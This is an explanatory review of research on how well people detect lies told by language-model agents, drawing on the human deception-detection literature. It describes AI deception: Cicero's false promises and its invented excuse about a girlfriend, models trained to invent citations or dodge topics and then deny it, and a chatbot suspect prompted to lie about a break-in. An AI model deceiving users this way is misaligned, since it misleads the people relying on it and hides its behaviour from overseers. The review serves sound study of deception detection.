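# Human accuracy at detecting lies told by language-model agents

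## What counts as a lie by a language model, and what counts as catching it

Psychologists have long studied how well people can tell when another person is lying to them. More recently, researchers have studied whether people notice when a chatbot states something false, hides what it intends to do, or misrepresents what it is.

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game built around such a case. At 9:30 one evening, someone breaks into a fictional university's computers, takes the passwords to its bank accounts and buys enough equipment to build a small supercomputer. The player, as detective, asks one suspect, a university chatbot, what it was doing at the time. It replies that it was monitoring daily activities and answering users' requests, "the typical quiet evening of a digital assistant". If the chatbot is the culprit, this alibi is a lie. The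 player has no logs and must decide whether to believe it from the conversation alone.

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next, which lets it carry on a conversation. Developers train the model further to answer as a helpful and honest assistant, but it can still speak as other characters. A language-model agent is a system that uses such a model to converse, or to act toward a goal, over several steps. Whoever deploys the agent usually steers it with a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see.

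An agent tells an instructed lie when it has permission to lie or an experimenter orders it to, and an unprompted lie when it lies without either, usually because the lie serves its goal. Any lies the guilty suspect tells in the detective game are instructed. Both suspects run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and only their system prompts make one of them guilty. The innocent suspect's prompt orders it never to lie, while the guilty suspect's prompt describes the crime and adds, "You may lie, deceive, or mislead the detective if it helps you survive".

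### Defining a lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, so he is lying, even though the comrade turns out to be there. A speaker who says something false but believes it has made a mistake rather than lied. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

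A lie by a language model is a statement that the model treats as false but makes to get the listener to believe it. A false statement that the model does not treat as false is an error, which many writers call a hallucination.

Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. Roy Sorensen, for example, defines it as just asserting what one does not believe. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) instead drops the requirement that the speaker disbelieve what they say, because it is hard to say whether AI systems literally believe anything and because the risk to the listener is the same either way. It defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes weakening a definition until AI systems fit it as tempting. Park and colleagues'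 definition also covers a model's habit of repeating common misconceptions from its training text, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. That may suit a survey of risks, but a study of lie detection needs to distinguish lies from errors.

### Five hard cases

An invented citation is usually an error. A model with no suitable paper to cite may produce a plausible author, title and year because such details tend to follow that kind of question. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to make up academic references when answering questions about AI safety. These models openly mentioned the habit in their written reasoning, which is separate from the reply, but denied it when asked directly, and that denial is a lie. A reader could not tell from the reference alone whether it came from a mistaken model or from one trained to invent references.

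A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it. Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, seems to have broken promises of both kinds. Park and colleagues examined its game records. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. This promise to England was a lie when Cicero sent it. Cicero also agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. These messages are compatible with a change of plan, in which case Cicero broke its word without lying.

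A true answer can mislead. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she went out with him last night. On the traditional definition Mary deceives John without lying, although some philosophers would call her answer a lie. The guilty chatbot's prompt in the break-in case includes a similar instruction to change the subject "without directly lying" if the detective asks what it was doing at nine o'clock, so a player can lose to a chatbot that has said nothing false.

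A user who asks a model to play a poisoner in a story knows that the poisoner's words are fiction, so the model is no more lying than an actor on stage. The case is different if the listener does not know about the role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." and then asked them about the shape of the Earth. They count the resulting falsehoods as lies because a user would receive the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Cooney and colleagues are more doubtful, since a role may lead the model to adopt the false belief sincerely. For the narrower question of whether people notice, von Klinski and colleagues' argument seems better, because a listener who cannot see the role faces the same task whether or not the model believes what it says. A further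 objection, which bears on much of the experimental evidence, is that an instructed lie may never be more than role-play.

A bluff can be a lie only if the bluffer states something. The poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding, but a bet is not a statement. A negotiator who bluffs by saying "That is the highest I can go" does make a statement. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that this is not a lie between two hardened negotiators, because neither vouches for the truth of such remarks. On the traditional definition, whether it is a lie depends on whether the speaker hopes to be believed. Players of *Diplomacy* generally do, so their false assurances count as lies. The rules permit these lies, which puts the other players on their guard.

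### What a model believes

All of this assumes that a model can treat a statement as false. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, while representationalists also require internal representations of a particular kind. Experimenters have mostly avoided the dispute by asking whether a model behaves consistently enough that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs.

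Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. For highly capable models, the number put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models scored much lower. This makes it reasonable to speak of beliefs in the stronger models, though it does not settle what a belief is.

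The usual test for a lie relies on the same kind of consistency. The experimenter asks the model a question several times when it has no incentive to answer falsely. If the answers agree, the experimenter treats them as the model's belief and counts a contrary statement elsewhere as a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief on that point, and so as unable to lie about it. They also put the model under pressure, for instance in a task where a falsehood would be convenient, and compare its statements there with its neutral answers. Von Klinski and colleagues collect five answers under the bare prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

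*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the logic with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The answer is Intel. The experimenter asks the question once on its own, and again after the user has said they are loyal to Intel's rival AMD.

| Answers to the plain question | Answers after the user professes loyalty to AMD | Reading |
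|---|---|---|
| Intel every time | Intel every time | Truthful |
| Intel every time | AMD every time | Lie |
| AMD every time | AMD every time | Error |
| A different company each time | A different company each time | Guess |

There is some evidence that the distinction between lies and errors is real. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with the computing power used to train them (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60). If lies were only a kind of error, we would expect accuracy and honesty to improve together.

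Wu and colleagues object to this test because nobody has shown that the unpressured answer is honest; a model might lie there too. They instead use logic puzzles whose answers can be computed, and look for models that fail a long puzzle but correctly answer a shorter question it depends on. They concede that a model would do the same if it found the long puzzle too hard, so they also check whether its answers lean systematically toward one kind.

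A model's beliefs may also change. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs shift as a model reasons, so what it says by default may differ from what it treats as true halfway through a conversation. Ren and colleagues avoid pressure prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change the model's mind rather than tempt it to lie. Training makes beliefs even harder to identify. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it without any belief on the matter. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively and, for most of them, found little evidence of the beliefs that would make their statements lies. The test is most reliable for simple facts that a model states the same way every time.

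### Facts, intentions, and values or identity

Lies also differ in what they are about, which changes what a listener needs to expose them. A listener can check a claim about the world, such as the date of a battle or the side effects of a drug, against the facts. This can show that the claim is false, but showing that it was a lie also requires the test of belief.

A claim about the speaker's intentions is false if the speaker had a different plan at the time of speaking. What the speaker does later is weak evidence of this, because plans change. The order of Cicero's messages shows that it lied to England about the North Sea, since it had agreed on the invasion with Germany before it reassured England. England could not see the messages to Germany. A person talking to an agent is usually in the same position and cannot see the agent's other conversations or its written reasoning.

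Claims about identity or values concern what the speaker is or what it cares about. Some are plainly true or false. After the computers running it broke down for ten minutes, Cicero told a human player that it had been away because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Anyone who knew that Cicero was a program would have known this was false. Claims about values are harder to check, because the evidence is a pattern of behaviour across many situations. One of Cooney and colleagues' models dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for meat recipes, and denies doing so when a user asks. A long series of evasive replies, compared with willing answers on other subjects, would contradict the denial, though a single evasive reply about a recipe would prove little.

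What a model says about its own knowledge can also contradict its behavior. Cooney and colleagues trained another model to believe that its user was a woman. The model used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but then told the user that it had no information about their gender. A user who thought to compare these two ordinary exchanges could see the contradiction.

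### Four things an experiment can measure

"Catching a lie" can have several meanings, and experiments that seem to address the same question often measure different things. A person may notice that a statement is false, or that the speaker means to deceive, perhaps without knowing which statement is false. Some studies test whether people can tell that the author is a machine. Others measure whether the listener was persuaded, based on what that person believes or does afterwards.

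*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a sales agent that knows its product's faults and has the job of selling it anyway. Suppose such an agent is selling a vacuum cleaner with a motor that overheats, and assures customers that the motor never overheats. One customer looks up the safety notices and sees that the claim is false but assumes it was an honest mistake, so she has detected the falsehood without detecting the lie. Another is sure from the first line that he is talking to a machine, but buys the vacuum cleaner. A third believes every word but doesn't buy because the price is too high, and an experimenter who counted only purchases would record her as having resisted the lie.

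The detective game measures whether players can identify the speaker that intends to deceive. Players know from the start that both suspects are machines, so recognising a machine doesn't help them. Spotting a falsehood may not help either. The innocent chatbot is scripted to be embarrassed about a malfunction that disabled it for about an hour from 9:20. If it had claimed to have spent a quiet evening answering requests, that alibi would also have been false, and a player who recognised this could have shut down the wrong machine.

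Resistance to persuasion is the easiest of the four to mistake for skill at detecting lies. A customer who disbelieves everything chatbots say will never fall for a lie, but will also reject every true answer.

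## How lie detection is scored, and how well people detect human lies

Since blanket disbelief would catch every lie, researchers look at how a judge treats true statements as well as lies.

The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 206 papers in which people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special equipment. On average, these judges recognised about 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths, so they mistook about 39 per cent of the truths for lies.

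Her hit rate, the share of lies that she calls lies, is 47 per cent. Her false-alarm rate, the share of true statements that she calls lies, is 39 per cent. She judges 47 lies and 61 truths correctly, so her accuracy over all 200 statements is 54 per cent. Her precision, the share of her accusations that are correct, is 47 out of 86, or 55 per cent.

She also has a truth bias, meaning that she judges too many statements true. She calls 114 of the 200 true, when only 100 are. The bias was much stronger in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), where people judging without any aid called only 19 per cent of statements lies, although they knew that half were.

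Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a judge separates lies from truths, whatever her readiness to accuse. Imagine that each statement leaves her with an impression of dishonesty, which may be weak or strong. Lies leave a slightly stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and she says "lie" whenever the impression passes some threshold. A suspicious judge sets a low threshold, which raises her hit rate and her false-alarm rate together. The distance between the average lie and the average truth, measured in standard deviations, stays the same wherever she puts the threshold. That distance is d':

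d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge with no ability has a d' of 0, and one who gets 84 per cent of both lies and truths right has a d' of about 2. For the typical judge, z(0.47) is −0.08 and z(0.39) is −0.28, so d' is 0.20. Bond and DePaulo calculated d' separately for 207 groups of judges and found a mean of 0.24.

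### How the share of lies changes the score

The figure of 54 per cent applies where lies and truths are equally common. Experimenters nearly always arrange this: 343 of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis heard half lies and half truths. For any other mixture, accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

| Share of lies (base rate) | Calculation | Accuracy | Precision | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
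|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 | 59.6% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 47 | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 × 61 + 0.9 × 47 | 48.4% | 92% | 10% |

The judge has the same skill in every row. She scores higher where lies are rare because she leans toward believing people, which makes her more accurate on truths than on lies. Levine, Park and McCornack documented this in 1999 and called it the veracity effect.

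A judge can therefore score well without catching any lies. Where one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 90 per cent of the time. Most accusations are also wrong when lies are this rare. If an assistant lied in one reply out of a hundred, a judge with these rates would be wrong in about 99 of every 100 accusations.

The table holds the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate constant as lies become more common. Bond and DePaulo doubt that these rates would stay constant, since people have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars who can choose their targets will pick trusting ones. According to Levine, most people rarely lie in ordinary life and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so an experiment in which half the statements are lies is an unusual setting. With this in mind, Levine and Serota (2025) reanalysed the 2006 meta-analysis in *A Fresh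 View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*. They worked from Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they are told unless something makes them suspicious.

### Choosing between two speakers

In most experiments the judge decides whether a single statement is a lie. In others, such as the detective game with two chatbot suspects, the judge knows that one of two speakers is lying and has to pick which. The same judge will score higher on this second, easier task.

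The usual way to compare the two tasks is the equal-variance model, in which the impressions left by lies and by truths both follow normal curves with the same spread. Set that spread at 1, the average truth at 0 and the average lie at d'. A judge of single statements who has no bias puts her threshold halfway between the averages, at d'/2. She is right about a lie when its impression falls above the threshold and right about a truth when it falls below. The chance is the same in both cases:

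single-statement accuracy = Φ(d'/2)

Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. With two speakers the judge needs no threshold, because she can compare the two impressions and pick the more dishonest one. The difference between them averages d'. Since the variances of two independent impressions add up, the standard deviation of the difference is √2. She is right whenever the difference comes out above zero:

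two-speaker accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

These formulas give about 54 per cent accuracy for single statements and about 56 per cent for pairs when d' is 0.2, and 54.8 and 56.7 per cent at the mean d' of 0.24. The gap grows with skill, so a judge who scores 70 per cent on single statements would score about 77 per cent on pairs. People who pick the liar from a pair 56 per cent of the time are therefore about as skilled as people who judge single statements with 54 per cent accuracy.

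Bias widens the gap further. A very trusting judge, also with a d' of 0.2, might call only 5 per cent of true statements lies. She would then catch about 7 per cent of lies and score 51 per cent on a balanced set of single statements. If she instead sees a true statement and a lie together and must pick the lie, she cannot believe both speakers, so she scores 56 per cent, like anyone else with the same d'.

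The conversion also assumes that the judge knows exactly one speaker is lying, has no preference for the first or the second, and forms the two impressions independently. Real pairs may not meet these assumptions. If both suspects answer the same awkward question, the awkwardness affects both impressions and cancels out when the judge compares them, so she could do better than the formula predicts. She could do worse if she has half forgotten the first speaker by the time the second finishes. There is little human evidence to check this against, because only four of the groups that Bond and DePaulo pooled had to choose between a person's lie and the same person's truth.

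### The human record

The papers in the 2006 meta-analysis date from 1941 to 2005 and cover 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers from one message per stranger, and the typical message lasted 52 seconds.

Accuracy varies little between studies. Average accuracy in a group of judges ranged from 31 to 73 per cent, but more than three quarters of the groups scored above 50 per cent and fewer than one in seven scored above 60. The most extreme results came from studies with few judgments, as expected from chance. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated the true standard deviation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points.

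They nevertheless argue that people have some ability. The gap between how people rate truths and how they rate lies is about 0.40 standard deviations, measured against the differences between judges. That is larger than roughly 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. The figure looks large because judges differ so little from one another, and it is different from d', which measures the gap against the spread of impressions. It shows that the advantage over guessing is real, but a judge who is right 54 times in 100 is of little practical use.

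People detect lies almost as accurately when they cannot see the speaker. Judges were right 54.0 per cent of the time with video and sound, 53.0 per cent with sound alone, and 50.5 per cent with silent video. In experiments that compared the media directly, people who read transcripts did better than those who watched silent video and not significantly worse than those who could hear the speaker. The use of typed messages therefore does not obviously make a chatbot's lies harder to detect than a human speaker's.

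Taking part in the conversation makes people more trusting. Judges who talked with the speaker called 65 per cent of statements true, compared with 56 per cent for outside observers. Controlled experiments found no significant difference in how well the two groups separated lies from truths. Some prior exposure to the speaker improves accuracy. In experiments that varied this exposure, accuracy was 55.9 per cent for judges who had it and 52.3 per cent for those who did not.

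Professional experience makes little difference to accuracy. The meta-analysis included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In the 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same messages, the non-experts did very slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. Across all the studies, experts scored 54.5 per cent and others 53.3 per cent, but this difference disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for how the studies differed. Experts did, however, call fewer statements true.

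*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a more recent study of interview transcripts in which experts did better than ordinary judges, with 59.4 per cent accuracy against 54.7 per cent. The interviewers had asked unexpected questions, which may have given experts more evidence to use. The result comes from a single set of transcripts, so it does not outweigh the earlier comparisons.

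### Why people miss lies

There are two main explanations for this record. People may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few signs to find.

When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they can tell that someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 countries was that liars avoid eye contact, but this is not a valid sign of lying. Bond and DePaulo thought that this stereotype of the tormented, guilty liar explained many of the mistakes people make in detecting lies. In their view, most liars feel too little guilt to fit the stereotype, while honest people who fear that nobody will believe them sometimes do fit it.

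Five years later Bond came to a different conclusion. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study judgments made from uncertain cues. A cue here is any feature of speech or behaviour that a judge could use to tell lies from truths. The model splits the accuracy of judgments, expressed as a correlation between verdicts and the truth, into three factors:

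accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict the judge's verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match)

The estimated accuracy was 0.21, the product of 0.36, 0.63 and 0.93. The last factor, which would be low if people relied on the wrong cues, is close to its maximum of 1, so correcting every mistaken belief about cues would raise accuracy only to about 0.23. In studies of human judgment on other subjects, cues predict the thing judged with an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.36 for lying. If cues predicted lying that well and people judged just as they do now, accuracy would rise to about 0.47.

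The matching figure of 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure it in individual studies. They calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies, and assumed that the parts of lying and of verdicts that the cues fail to predict are unrelated. In other fields these parts correlate slightly, and a similar correlation here would put the matching figure between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect matching would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so their main conclusion still holds.

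Their other analyses show why the surveys are misleading: what people say they look for is a poor guide to what influences their verdicts. Verdicts of "lie" correlate only weakly with eye contact (−0.15) and much more strongly with how competent the speaker seems (−0.59). People rely on broadly the right cues but treat them as far better evidence of lying than they are. Across 57 cues, the average correlation was 0.25 with a verdict of "lie" and only 0.09 with actual lying.

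Courses that teach people valid cues to lying improve their lie-detection scores slightly or not at all. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, teaching people bogus cues also improved their scores slightly.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, still list reliance on nonverbal behaviour as a second cause of failure alongside weak cues. But their experiment suggests that people have a fair sense of what a lie looks like. They asked participants to rewrite true stories so that a lie-detecting program would classify them as false, and about half succeeded, apparently by making targeted use of cues to deception. Participants had up to ten tries with feedback after each, so they may have learned some of this during the task. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You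 So!*, found that people's beliefs about verbal cues were associated with how well they recognised truths but not with how well they recognised lies.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four language models judged 700 statements, sometimes with writings on one of seven theories of deception to consult. The models' bias depended on the theory, with the share of statements judged true ranging from 32 to 88 per cent. Their accuracy stayed at about 54.5 per cent with or without the theories. People may respond differently to instruction, but this pattern is what one would expect if the statements contained few usable signs of lying.

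Weak cues cannot fully explain why people detect lies poorly, because statistical methods do better with the same kind of material. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples in which researchers had measured several cues and used a formula to predict who was lying. The formulas were right nearly 70 per cent of the time. Programs trained on examples of lies and truths average 74.4 per cent, according to a later meta-analysis that Pfründer and colleagues cite. People probably do worse partly because they judge inconsistently, which the middle factor of the lens model (0.63) reflects. The comparison also somewhat favours the programs, because they learn from labelled examples, which a person meeting a stranger does not have. Loconte and colleagues also note that the programs transfer poorly to new subjects.

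The cues may be even weaker than these analyses suggest. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, review simulations showing that if journals slightly favored positive results, the published evidence could have arisen even if people could not use any cue to spot a lie.

Some researchers object that students who lie in these experiments have little to lose, while a liar with a great deal at stake will feel fear or guilt and give something away. The 2014 meta-analysis tested this and found that lies were about equally detectable whether or not the speaker had a strong motive or strong feelings. The evidence from human judges is more mixed. Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to catch in experiments that varied motivation directly, but across the literature as a whole, motivated speakers just looked less honest, whether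 or not they were lying.

### Methods that reach about 70 per cent

Studies occasionally report that people detected lies with about 70 per cent accuracy. Bond and DePaulo attribute these results to chance because they came from tests with few messages and from only some of the judges or tests in a study. Later researchers have reported similar scores more regularly by changing what the judge does. Loconte and colleagues list methods such as checklists for scoring a statement's content, special interviewing strategies, and simple rules like judging by detail alone.

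The most widely used checklist is Criterion-Based Content Analysis, which some courts admit as evidence. An assessor looks for features that supposedly mark a real memory, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Some of its reported accuracy comes from statistical formulas applied to the assessors' scores rather than from the assessors' own verdicts. Brennen and Magnussen's best guess is that treating the two as the same inflated accuracy by 12 percentage points. Correcting for this would lower it from about 70 to 58 per cent.

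Even the uncorrected figure would be hard to apply to a single witness. According to the same review, an assessor who wanted to catch 95 per cent of lies would also judge 75 per cent of true statements to be lies. An assessor who wanted to accuse only 1 per cent of truthful people would catch fewer than 9 per cent of liars. Both cases correspond to a d' of about 1, which is equivalent to 69 per cent accuracy without bias.

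Another group of methods makes lying take more effort. An interviewer may ask for the story in reverse order, ask questions the speaker could not have prepared for, or encourage the speaker to say more. One meta-analysis found that training in this approach raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. Critics reanalysed the same data, found a much smaller advantage, and showed that the most favourable results came from the least reliable measurements. Eight hours of training in a related method raised experienced police officers' accuracy from barely above chance to around 90 per cent, but much of the evidence for this method comes from a single laboratory. Brennen and Magnussen do not consider any of these methods ready for practical use.

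By contrast, judging by detail alone gives the judge less to do. She asks only how detailed a statement is and treats a sparse account as a lie. Detail is a sensible cue, since Markowitz and Levine describe it as the one that deception researchers most commonly accept. But the judge needs to know how much detail to expect. Brennen and Magnussen point out that people who judge a series of statements gradually learn what is normal for that series and adjust their threshold. A police officer with one statement from one suspect cannot do this. They propose giving each participant a single statement, or counting only each participant's first judgment. The detail rule has not been tested this way, so the 70 per cent figure may overstate how accurate it would be on an isolated claim.

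The strategic use of evidence has held up best, and it relies less on reading the speaker. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which every participant handled a briefcase and some stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, both thieves and innocent people gave plausible reasons for having touched it, and observers could not tell them apart. When the interviewer withheld the fingerprints and first asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase, thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence. Brennen and Magnussen recommend this approach as the best general advice currently available. The interviewer lets the person talk freely, then introduces what is already known late and gradually. This works only when the interviewer has evidence that the liar does not realise the interviewer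 has.

Knowing what a speaker stands to gain can help even more. In experiments reported in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who saw the speakers' behaviour and also learned about their incentives separated lies from truths almost perfectly. A follow-up showed that the behaviour had not revealed who was lying. The result is an upper limit, because the researchers designed the incentive to predict lying, and outside the laboratory many people with a motive to lie tell the truth.

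Most experiments remove information such as physical evidence and other people's accounts to isolate what people can learn from speech and behaviour. Outside the laboratory, people rely heavily on this information. In a survey that Bond and DePaulo cite, participants who were asked how they had discovered a lie seldom mentioned anything the liar did at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

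## Why people might believe a machine: the truth default and the idea that machines do not lie

People often discover a lie only days or weeks later, but that doesn't explain why they believed it at the time. One explanation is that people believe by default, as Timothy Levine holds in his truth-default theory, which he developed for human speakers. Another, which applies only to machines, is that people may think machines do not lie. Either would explain why people believe a chatbot's lies, but a warning should affect the two differently.

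### Most messages are honest

Truth-default theory starts from the premise that most of what people tell each other is honest. *A few prolific liars in Japan* cites a diary study in which college students told about two lies a day and non-students about one, and a Japanese replication with very similar results. According to the theory, most people lie less often than these averages suggest, because a few prolific liars push them up. Someone who believes everything is therefore usually right. Levine argues in *When to believe lies* that if nobody could take honesty for granted, people could not bear the burden of assessing every piece of information they received.

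It is harder to say whether the premise that lies are rare holds for language models, because that depends on who deployed the model and why. A prolific human liar reaches only the people he deals with, but an AI sales agent instructed to hide a product's fault may lie to every customer who asks about it. Lies could therefore be rare across all chatbots and still be that agent's normal answer to questions about the fault.

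A model that never lies can still give false answers by mistake, so Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, states the premise in terms of accuracy: most information is accurate enough, and people do not consider whether it is true unless something prompts them to. He begins with students who used references that an AI system had hallucinated. On his account, these students may never have considered whether the references were genuine.

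### Belief as the resting state

Levine also holds that people believe what they are told without deciding to. In an ordinary conversation, the possibility that a statement is a lie does not come to mind, and disbelieving it takes effort. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* notes a similar claim in the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's "Spinozan" model of belief.

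If this is right, the familiar figure of 54 per cent accuracy describes people in an unusual state, since the experimenter has just asked them to look for lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people catch almost no lies when nobody has raised the possibility of lying. His favourite example is research assistants who pose as participants in experiments. He writes that real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy is near zero. He bases this on his experience as a researcher rather than a count, and participants with a vague suspicion might not mention it. But the example is close to the situation of someone who chats with an agent posing as a person, since both involve a lie about identity told to someone who has had no warning.

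In 1990 McCornack and Levine found that warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias without removing it, and Kim and Levine later replicated the result. Levine reports that suspicious judges gain about as much accuracy on lies as they lose on truths. A warning therefore shifts their threshold for calling a statement a lie but leaves d', their ability to tell lies from truths, about the same.

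Levine argues that people default to believing others because they depend on cooperation, especially within their own groups, and questioning everything would slow it down. A chatbot belongs to nobody's group, so the default might be weaker with machines. But if the question of honesty does not arise, it is unclear why the kind of speaker should matter until the listener starts to think about it. The theory alone does not settle this, so an experimenter would have to give unwarned people the same statements from a speaker they believe is human and from one they know is a machine.

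### What makes people suspicious

Levine's triggers for suspicion include a known motive to lie, behaviour that seems dishonest, a contradiction with what the listener already knows, and a warning from a third party.

In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants read statements about sexual harassment, and most of those who received no background information judged all three statements true. Information suggesting that the speaker had a motive to lie made participants less likely to believe a statement, unless its quality was high. People may therefore still believe a speaker who has a motive to lie if the account is good, and language models easily produce good accounts.

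Users also have little chance of seeing the motive behind a model's output. People know that a car dealer profits from a sale, but a chatbot has no income or reputation. Any motive usually belongs to whoever deployed it, and the instructions that reflect that motive are in a system prompt the user cannot read. The user therefore lacks the knowledge of incentives that greatly helped the judges in Bond, Howard and colleagues' experiments. Some users may still infer the motive. For example, a shopper who finds a chatbot on a manufacturer's website could reasonably suspect that it is there to sell.

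Contradictions should help a listener detect a model's lies as well as a person's, provided the listener knows the subject. But people often consult a chatbot because they do not know the subject, and even a listener who spots a false statement may think it is a hallucination rather than a lie.

News about AI errors could act as a third-party warning before any conversation begins, but its effect may not last. *A Beacon of Trustworthiness* (2025), which applies truth-default theory to news coverage of generative AI, points out that under this theory people who leave the default eventually return to it. Such news also tends to draw attention to mistakes rather than deception. Personal experience may do the same. When Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about false or misleading output from ChatGPT, the types people had met most often were over-simplified and outdated information. That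 experience gives people reason to check whether an answer is out of date, but not to wonder whether the chatbot is hiding its purpose.

### Objections to the theory

Some psychologists accept that people lean toward belief but deny that this is a default. In Chris Street's Adaptive Lie Detector account, people look for reliable cues and make an informed guess when they find none. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, similarly describe truth bias as an "educated guess" based on the fact that most communication is honest. The two theories make much the same prediction for ordinary human conversation, but they differ when the speaker has a bad reputation. If people guess from experience, someone who thinks chatbots often state falsehoods should doubt them from the start, without any further trigger.

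The judges in a study by von Schenk and colleagues made far fewer accusations than one would expect from the known share of lies, even though they earned a bonus for being right. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people are making an educated guess.

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest another reason for this restraint, which is that a false accusation harms the person accused and can make the accuser look bad. In their experiment, the judges also knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. A judge might therefore have doubts and still answer "true". If this accounts for much of the truth bias, people should be more willing to accuse a chatbot, which cannot lose a bonus or have its feelings hurt.

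Researchers also disagree about whether suspicion helps. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) induced distrust in some participants, who then rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. Participants led to feel trust rated the liars as more deceitful. Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust makes people deliberate and so rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine replies that cues such as looking away are nearly useless rather than reliably misleading, so relying on them should push accuracy toward chance, not far below it. He suspects that the studies used unusual speakers. Some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, and a small sample may contain too many of both. Levine's argument is stronger, since hundreds of earlier results show people slightly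 above chance, but his point about small samples applies equally to studies that show suspicion helping.

The theory is also hard to test. Asking someone whether a statement is honest counts as a trigger, so an experimenter who asks can no longer observe the default. The experimenter can instead watch what unwarned people do, but their actions may have other causes, as with the customer who rejects a vacuum cleaner because of its price. Unless researchers name the triggers in advance, the theory can explain any outcome, because they can attribute suspicion to some trigger and a lack of suspicion to the absence of one.

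### Do people think a machine can lie?

People who say that "machines do not lie" may mean that machines cannot lie, that machines could lie but have no reason to, or that machines are accurate. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone who sees a chatbot as a program that predicts text may think it cannot lie but still expect it to be wrong often.

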